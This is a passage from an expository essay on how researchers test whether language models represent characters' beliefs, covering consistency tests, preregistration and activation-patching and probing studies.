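The researchers then moved the problem to a foreign film festival. The character doesn't speak the language and can choose between a screening in 5 minutes and one in 90 minutes. The films are 120 minutes long and are action, romance or both. The earlier screening replaces the box and waiting replaces walking, so each of the 243 fruit stories has a counterpart. GPT-4o's predictions again matched the full program best, though less closely than before. Its fruit predictions were a poor guide to its film predictions (correlation 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.56).

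The two settings, which Muchovej and colleagues treat as logically equivalent, differ in one respect. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who likes romance and dislikes action has to sit through both in an action romance, and might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure romance. This applies to 18 of the 243 stories. A perfect belief tracker who waited in those 18 would get a correlation of about 0.78 between the settings, not 1.

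Slips also lower the correlation a great deal when most of the answers are the same. A model that followed the full program in both settings but gave the wrong answer at random 10% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.47. Muchovej and colleagues correlated probabilities, which should be less noisy than single answers, so slips are unlikely to explain the whole result. But their correlation of 0.48 is still weaker evidence against a shared theory than it looks.

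### When a model contradicts itself

Someone with a theory of how beliefs lead to actions can also use it to infer what a person believed from what they did. Muchovej and colleagues told GPT-4o what the character did and asked it for the missing belief, desire, or both. Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well from fruit to films (a correlation of 0.78), but its joint inferences (0.39) and its inferences about desires (0.18) did not.

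They also compared these inferences with the model's own predictions. Suppose Jason likes only apples, and a model gives a 0.9 probability that he will open the basket if he thinks only the basket holds apples, and 0.1 if he thinks both containers do. He opens the basket. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first one a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the model gives that belief a probability of only 0.4 when asked directly, it isn't using the same theory to infer beliefs as to predict actions. The comparison needs no human answers, so it would not penalise a model for having an unusual but coherent theory.

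GPT-4o failed this test in both settings. It also fell short on an easier test, in which the researchers gave the model a belief or desire it had inferred and checked only whether it then predicted what the character had done. They conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than saying they fall short of near-perfect agreement. The first test also depends on how likely each belief was beforehand. For example, a reader who knows that the box really holds oranges may assume that Jason probably knows it too.

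Muchovej and colleagues require theory of mind to be a single causal theory that works for both fruit and films, and for both prediction and explanation. The results are evidence that GPT-4o lacked such a theory. But mindreading requires only that a model represent what Jason believes and use that to reach its answer. A model could do this while using one procedure to predict and another to explain, or while understanding beliefs well but misjudging how much people mind waiting. The correlation of 0.78 for beliefs fits the second possibility.

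It is also unclear how consistent people would be. Jones and colleagues point out that people's scores on one theory-of-mind test often don't correlate with their scores on another. That concerns differences between people, whereas Muchovej and colleagues looked for contradictions within one model. Still, it is a good reason to give the fruit and film stories to people before expecting a model to agree with itself almost perfectly. Carrying over well wouldn't prove much either, since a rule of always choosing the nearer container and the earlier film would carry over perfectly.

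The researchers tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other models to do similarly, but that is a guess, and the result can't be extended to the models of late 2026.

### The best of several poor explanations

The program that fits best in a comparison may still fit badly. Suppose a model answers "fridge" to 7 of the 12 stories with a phone call. The same formula gives 19⁷/19⁵ = 361 in favour of mindreading over the revised absence rule. But mindreading with 5% slips would produce such a score less than once in 5,000 tests, while guessing would produce it 19% of the time. Guessing should therefore have its own column, and researchers should check whether the winning explanation could plausibly have produced the answers.

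Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, ran such a check. They used a game of 150 rounds in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee against an algorithm that adapted to them. The researchers fitted four programs to the choices:

- a fixed mix of working and shirking, with no learning
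- reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has paid off and does not represent the employer
- first-order beliefs, which predict the employer's next choice from past ones
- second-order beliefs, which also allow for how the employer will react to the employee's own choices

The second-order program fitted best for people and for GPT-5, while reinforcement learning fitted best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt. The researchers then had each best-fitting program play the game and compared its choices with the real ones. The reinforcement learning program for DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek itself had worked in 1.4%. That program had fitted best only because the others fitted even worse. The second-order program came much closer to GPT-5. It worked in 32% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 34%, and earned about as much, but it changed its choice in only 43%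 of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%. For people, it matched all three measures.

When the models were prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own, the second-order program became the best fit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the prompt added a step that is part of that program. Gemini's predictions of the employer's choice were also worse than chance, so a good fit to this program doesn't show that a model understood its opponent.

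### What preregistration adds

A table of predictions is more convincing if readers can verify that it was written before the results were known. Researchers can make this possible by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, materials and analysis plan with a time stamp before they collect any data.

Trott and colleagues published two such plans for their 2022 study. One covered the test of whether GPT-3's log odds depended on what the character knew. The other covered the human experiment and the test of whether the character's knowledge still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for GPT-3's log odds. The second plan also fixed the rule for excluding inattentive participants. People scored higher than GPT-3 only when this rule was applied, so without the plan, readers could suspect the researchers of choosing the rule to get that result. The plans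 did not include the comparison of GPT-3 models of different sizes, which the paper labels exploratory.

Jones and colleagues preregistered four of the six studies in EPITOME, a battery of theory-of-mind tests, so that they couldn't choose materials or analyses to suit the results. For each test that varied what a character knew, they asked whether the character's knowledge changed GPT-3's answers, and whether it explained anything about people's answers beyond what GPT-3's answers explained. In one test, a speaker says it is cold when the heater is broken. People were less likely to take the remark as a request if the speaker knew about the heater, but GPT-3 took every such remark as a request.

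These analyses test only whether a character's knowledge affects the answers, so they can't exclude the revised absence rule for the false-belief passages. A plan can exclude a rival explanation only if it states what that explanation predicts. Otherwise the decisive comparison may end up being exploratory, as in the experiment with the cow and the cat.

Some predictions fall between planned and exploratory. The 2022 study found the effect of "thinks" without having planned to test for it. In 2026, Trott and colleagues turned it into a hypothesis and tested it on 41 other models and on the human answers from 2022. The test on the models was fresh, but the test on the human answers was not entirely so, because those answers already existed. As another safeguard, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote Kosinski's forty tasks, according to Keller and Eisenmann. This keeps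 an author from tailoring stories to the expected result, but it doesn't restrict how the researcher later prompts the models or scores their answers.

### Why it is weaker for language models

An experiment with people takes weeks and costs money, which limits how many versions a researcher can try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, in reply to the objection that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Suppose a model's answers do not depend on what David knows, and a researcher tries fifteen prompts, each with a 5% chance of a falsely significant result. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The researcher could then preregister the prompt that produced it and run it again.

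To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an arbitrary number, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed a human-like effect and presented the result as robust. An accidental double space changed GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag, so tests of mindreading may be just as sensitive.

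Vaccaro's remedy is a more detailed plan. It includes the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. To claim that a result is robust, a researcher has to list all the variations in advance and report every one. Publishing the code afterwards doesn't replace this, because the code reproduces only the version that the researcher kept. A researcher could still lie about the trial runs, though a public record makes lying riskier.

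Vaccaro also recommends keeping complete records of prompts and answers, because closed models can change under the same name. Developers also withdraw models, so nobody can now repeat Trott and colleagues' 2022 study on the version of GPT-3 they used.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make trial runs harmless. The researcher uses existing models to settle the procedure, publishes it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the procedure is published, nobody can tune a prompt to it. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the wait for a qualifying model would have averaged about two weeks.

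They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time, so the researchers counted a combination of model and prompt as a false result if it chose the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Of 44 false results, 32 (73%) did not recur on the next model. In the other task, models tried to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and 17 of 23 false results did not recur. In the preregistered run of the researchers' own protocol, 6 of 7 false results did not recur.

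The figure for the food diaries is close to what we would expect from chance. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31% of cases, so about 69% of false results caused by chance alone should disappear in a new set of answers. The next model therefore seems to have helped mainly by supplying new answers. That is still useful, because the old model would tend to repeat its answers at low randomness settings. But the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that bias every model in the same direction.

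For research on mindreading, the protocol suits claims about a class of models, such as "new frontier models use what a character learns by phone", but it can't settle whether a particular existing model does so. Publishing the stories in advance also lets the next model train on them. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the plan private until the test is over and publishing only its cryptographic hash beforehand, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the text hasn't changed.

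### Patching a rule after the fact

Even a perfect plan restricts only the rivals that are in it. After the results come in, a critic can always propose another rule, as sceptics have done in the debate about visible cues in animal research. Suppose a model gives the mindreading answer every time, and the critic patches the absence rule after each result:

| Result | Patched rule | Next story on which it differs from mindreading |
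|---|---|---|
| "Fridge" when David watches and then goes out | Garage if he was out during the move | Marta phones to tell him |
| "Fridge" after the phone call | Garage if he was out during the move, unless Marta leaves word of the new place | Marta leaves a voicemail that he hasn't played |
| "Garage" with the unplayed voicemail | Garage if he was out during the move, unless he hears the new place named | He hears it but takes it for a joke |

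Each patched rule fits all the earlier results, but that fit doesn't count in its favour, because the critic wrote the rule to match them. Suppose there are six stories with two possible answers each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of answers. If a model mindreads but errs on 5% of stories, it will produce the exact pattern that mindreading predicts with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%. A critic who would have found a rule for any pattern, and had no reason to expect one more than another, in effect assigns each pattern a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. If the mindreading pattern occurs, the likelihood ratio is about 47 in favour of mindreading.

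The final patched rule also gives this pattern a probability of 74%, but it is only one of the many rules the critic might have ended up with. Before the test, the critic had to divide their confidence among all of them, which left little for this one. The critic can still support the patched rule by stating its predictions for new stories, such as the one about the joke, before anyone tests the model on them. If the rule predicts the model's answers correctly and the mindreading explanation does not, the earlier patching no longer matters much.

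Defenders of mindreading have to meet the same standard. When a model says that David will look in the garage although he is standing in front of the glass door, a defender can say that the model tracks beliefs but doesn't know what glass is. This is a patch too, and blaming an auxiliary demand is justified only if removing it improves the answers. The patch therefore predicts that the model will succeed once the story explains that people can see through glass, but that prediction failed for the two models that Pi and colleagues tested.

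As the critic adds exceptions, the rule also becomes a different kind of rule, something like "name the last place that David has learned of and taken seriously, however he learned of it". To follow it, a model has to keep a record of what David has accepted as true, separate from where the wine really is, and use that record to choose the answer. A critic may still call this a heuristic, but it now meets the definition of mindreading.

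## Changing a represented belief inside the model

A model's answers are only indirect evidence that it keeps a record of what David believes. Researchers who can download the model can also look for that record in its activations, change it, and check whether the answer changes to match. They start from a matched pair of stories, as in the other tests, but alter the model's internal state instead of the text.

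### One swap, step by step

Two versions of the wine story differ only in whether David sees Marta move the wine from the garage to the fridge. He is out in the recipient story and watches her in the donor story. Both end with "David thinks the wine is in the".

1. Run the model on the donor story and save its activations at the final word in one of the middle layers. The model answers "fridge".
2. Run it on the recipient story. It answers "garage".
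3. Run the recipient story again, but overwrite the activations at that word and layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers then finish the computation.

If the answer changes to "fridge", the copied activations carried information that affects the answer. That information may be that David knows about the move, or it may be the answer itself, if the model had already computed "fridge" by that layer. The interpretation therefore depends on which layer and word are chosen. Copying the activations for all the words that differ at the start of the computation is the same as editing the text, and copying those for the final word at the end is the same as writing in the answer.

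The ambiguity goes away if the donor story uses different places. Suppose that in the donor story David watches Marta move the wine from the cellar to the attic.

| What the copied activations carry | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses for this question | garage |
| The finished answer | attic |
| That David knows the new place | fridge |

"Fridge" is now the answer to neither story, so the swap can't have copied it from the donor.

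The revised absence rule could still produce "fridge". A model that follows it tracks whether David was out during the move, and the swap may have changed only that. A donor story in which David is out but Marta phones him would help test this. If the model follows the rule, the copied activations would encode that he was out, and the answer would stay "garage".

### Why reading a belief out is weaker evidence

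A simpler method is to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict David's belief from the activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) did this for individual attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads accurately predicted what an all-knowing reader would believe. Probes on most heads did no better than a baseline at predicting the protagonist's belief, but probes on some heads could predict both beliefs.

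A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the probe and the model being separate systems. For example, a probe for David's belief might succeed by detecting the word "watches", even if the model uses different information to answer.

Probing and intervention can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that a probe and a language model both relied on with features that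 only the probe relied on. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret, though. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from an agent's activations predicted how settled its choice of action was, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. None of the researchers' interventions reliably controlled the action. They note that they changed only certain layers and directions, so the representation may still matter.

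### Controls for a swap

Activations hold many kinds of information at once, so researchers often copy only a part of them. They pick a subspace, which is a small set of directions among the thousands available, and combine the two runs:

new activations = donor's part inside the subspace + recipient's part outside it

The first control is to copy a random subspace of the same size. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows why it is needed. Its items gave an object one colour in reality and another in, say, a painting, and a swap was supposed to make Qwen2.5-3B name the painting's colour. Copying a single random direction did this 58% of the time. A direction computed by subtracting one average from another, the method behind the "think" direction in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, did no better, though without the random control its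 58% could have passed for a modest success. A direction trained for the purpose reached 88%, and four trained directions reached 100%.

Random directions also vary widely in their effects. When the researchers added directions instead of copying them, three random draws on the same task changed between 2% and 57% of answers. The researchers therefore used 20 random draws for comparison.

Another control changes the facts but keeps the belief the same. David is out in both stories, but in the donor story Marta puts the wine in the shed instead of the fridge. He thinks it is in the garage either way, so copying the part that supposedly holds his belief should change nothing. If the model now completes "The wine is in the" with "shed", that part also holds facts about the wine.

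The swap should also leave the answers about other characters unchanged. Suppose it makes the model treat David as ignorant of a move he watched, so the model says he thinks the wine is in the garage. Marta moved the wine herself, so the model should still say she thinks it is in the fridge. If the answer about Marta changes too, the swap has changed a record that someone is mistaken, rather than one specifically about David. OLMo 2 13B's answers about Marta gave some reason to expect this change.

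*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes closest to this last control. It studies transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict sequences of tokens from interacting agents. The researchers replaced one agent's belief at a time and compared the network's predictions with those Bayes' rule gives for the new set of beliefs. They also tried an edit that should have no effect and one that used a belief from an unrelated sequence. They could change each agent's belief separately. But these beliefs are probabilities in a mathematical model of the agents, so we can't infer from this result whether language models keep story characters' beliefs separate in the same way.

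### Beer, coffee and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, ran a long series of swaps on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated them on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, all open models from 2024. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, so when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". Each of the three models answered at least 88% of such questions correctly. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all with questions the model had answered correctly.

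They hypothesized that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the markers of the matching character and container with each drink. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, it would look up which drink has their markers ("the second one") and then which word that is ("coffee"). The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

To test this, they used a donor story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new. The answer there is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the final token into the original story, where the answer is "coffee". The model should output "tea" if the activations carried the finished answer, or "beer", the first drink in the original story, if they carried only "the first drink".

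After layer 56, the swap produced "tea" in all 80 pairs, but between layers 34 and 52 it consistently produced "beer". The "beer" result is good evidence for the hypothesis, because "beer" isn't the right answer to either story and Carla has nothing to do with the beer.

The researchers found further support by swapping the markers on the characters and containers in the story. If the model copies these markers both to the drinks and to the question, the two copies should still match after the swap, and the answer should stay the same. The answer did stay the same, but when the researchers kept the activations for the drinks fixed, so that only the copy at the question changed, the model named the other drink.

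Other stories state whether one character can observe the other. Copying the activations for that sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activations for the question worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, copying either set alone failed, but copying both worked. This would be expected if the model puts a marker on the sentence about seeing and later uses a copy of that marker to find the sentence again.

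By the broad definition of mindreading, a marker for who can observe whom already counts as representing what someone perceived. But the stories are simple, and no character in them has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. The prompt also tells the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. The swaps therefore show how a model applies a rule about seeing and believing that the prompt has given it, but not whether it would use that rule unprompted.

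### Blue for Anna, red in reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use items in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. A typical item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model has to say "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it actually is.

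The study checked for two shortcuts before looking inside any model. One was naming the colour the model read last, so the study randomised the sentence order and compared scores for the two orders. This exposed the shortcut in Qwen2.5-3B on a task in which Carol sees one of two people paint a cup. The model got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went last.

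A model might also copy a colour from the text. A harder question tested this: Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. When both colours appeared in the text, a 3B model scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from picking one of the two at random, and it tended to name the real colour. When only one colour appeared, the same model could answer by copying it and scored 0.94, so that test alone would have made a model that couldn't do the task look almost perfect.

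The researchers ran their swaps on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters from three families: Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a subspace until copying it changed the answer as reliably as possible, then tested it on new items. To see whether a subspace trained on one question also controlled another, they calculated

transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect)

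A value of 0 is no better than a random subspace, and 1 is full control.

The first test compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that follow from what someone saw. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, then Carol should think it is blue. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with transfer of 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was only 0.47. Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about seeing barely changed stated beliefs.

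In the next experiment, the same kind of subspace, at the word for the colour, controlled answers about reality almost as well as answers about belief (0.87 to 0.95 in the main models). The researchers conclude that it is a general slot for a value. Stated and inferred beliefs share this subspace, but facts share it too, so the overlap is weak evidence for a representation specific to belief.

The slot also illustrates the weakness of probes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, yet swapping the slot at that same word shifted answers about both.

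The researchers found the difference between belief and reality at the end of the question instead. If the last sentence is "The cup is", the models usually name the real colour, red. The researchers copied a subspace into this prompt from a text that states a belief about another object in another colour, such as a green bowl. The answer would be "green" if the subspace carried the colour, or the believed colour of the cup, "blue", if it carried an instruction to report the belief. It was always "blue" in all three model families. The reverse swap made the models report reality instead of the belief.

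Steele and colleagues call this subspace a router. The routers for belief and reality are different subspaces, and using the wrong one produced at most 0.28 of the effect, below the limit of 0.30 they set before testing Mistral and OLMo 2. They also removed the routers from ordinary runs, without copying anything in. In OLMo 2 7B, this lowered accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0% and on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing a random subspace made almost no difference. The removal test is useful because a swap can cause a change through a part of the model that does nothing in normal use.

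In one control, copying the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers. Mistral kept the right answer in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for a random subspace, so the control was uninformative there. The researchers think the copied activations were slightly unlike those the model normally produces.

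The router experiments also leave out the hardest part of a false-belief task, which is inferring what the character believes. The text states Anna's belief, so the model only has to choose between two labelled colours. And since only Anna has a belief about the cup, a router for "what somebody believes" would work as well as one for what Anna believes. Adding a second character, Tom, who believes that the cup is green, would distinguish the two.

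### A mechanism that also serves paintings

In their companion paper on mental spaces, Steele and colleagues found that the router isn't specific to minds. They trained a subspace on one type of statement, such as "If things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to statements about beliefs, paintings and the past. The average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Belief was no more separate from the other types than those types were from one another.

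As with false photographs, a shared mechanism doesn't rule out mindreading. But a swap that separates belief from fact may be acting on a general mechanism for keeping any description separate from reality.

The same paper gives a reason to ask more than one question after a swap. The researchers told Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Swapping one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who got the object. Swapping another always changed who got it but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3. A swap could similarly change how the model completes "David thinks the wine is in the" without changing how it completes "David goes to get the wine from the". The model would then report a new belief but predict David's action from the old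 one, so both completions need testing.

### Switching parts off

Researchers can also disable a component and see which answers get worse. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had an AI research system do this with small open models. In one example, the text says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model is then asked either what James believes or where the final really is.

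In Pythia-1B, disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on questions about facts at 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Disabling random heads had little effect. Different parts of the model therefore matter for the two kinds of question.

However, the belief head may only be copying. Los Angeles is in the text, whereas New Jersey must come from the model's training, so repeating the city in the text always gives the right answer about James. The one-colour test has the same weakness, and a 3B model scored 0.94 on it without being able to do the task. A model that repeats the text would also keep perfect accuracy on beliefs after losing the other heads. Stating both cities in the text would test whether the head is only copying.

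*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested larger and newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on questions about what one character thinks another thinks. When the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event lowered the log probability of the answer by 12 to 17, a fall in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Hiding paragraphs about the intermediate characters had a much smaller effect. Many wrong answers were the right answer to a simpler question with fewer characters. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3, the paragraph that mattered most was the one that supported the answer to the simpler question, so the models had relied on evidence for the wrong perspective. A heuristic that searches for the right paragraph would also fail if that paragraph were missing, so the experiment explains errors better than it shows that correct answers came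 from a represented belief.

### Whether the mechanism works in other stories

A swap that succeeds in short template stories rules out heuristics that have no internal step corresponding to the one it changed, but it doesn't show which steps the model uses elsewhere. Swaps are usually scored by the share of pairs in which the model then gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high score supports the hypothesis for the pairs tested but doesn't establish that the model follows it exactly.

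Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues both tested how far their mechanisms carry over:

| Where they found it | Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | Beliefs inferred from seeing | The same value slot worked, with a transfer of 0.74–0.97 in base models |
| "Believes" | "Reckons" and "is convinced" | The same router worked in the one model tested |
| One type of statement, such as a hypothetical | Beliefs, paintings, the past | The same router worked, with a transfer of 0.71–0.89 |
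| Stories about drinks | BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs | Similar steps in similar layers, but in different subspaces |
| Two characters | Three characters | The same steps when nobody observes anyone; the models did too badly on the rest to test them |

The BigToM result is the most relevant to false-belief tests. In one pair, the original answer was "almond milk" and the donor's was "thrilling plot", but the swap produced "oat milk", the other option in the original story. So Llama-3-70B again seems to have looked up an answer by its position. But the subspaces that held this information differed significantly from those in the stories about drinks. Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they couldn't repeat all their experiments on BigToM because its stories often stop making sense when one detail changes.

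If the subspaces differ, researchers have to search again for each new kind of story, and a flexible enough search can make almost any network appear to follow almost any procedure. Steele and colleagues limited this risk by allowing only simple linear subspaces and by checking predictions they had not trained the subspaces to meet.

A stricter test would train a subspace on stories in which David either watches the move or misses it, and then keep that subspace fixed. The researcher would copy the activations in this subspace from new stories in which Marta phones him, or in which he stands behind a cold tovin curtain. If the subspace represents what David knows, copying them should make the model treat him as informed in both cases without changing its answers about anyone else. If the subspace only represents whether he left the room, the phone call should have no effect. Outsiders can't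 run this test on closed frontier models because it requires access to the activations.
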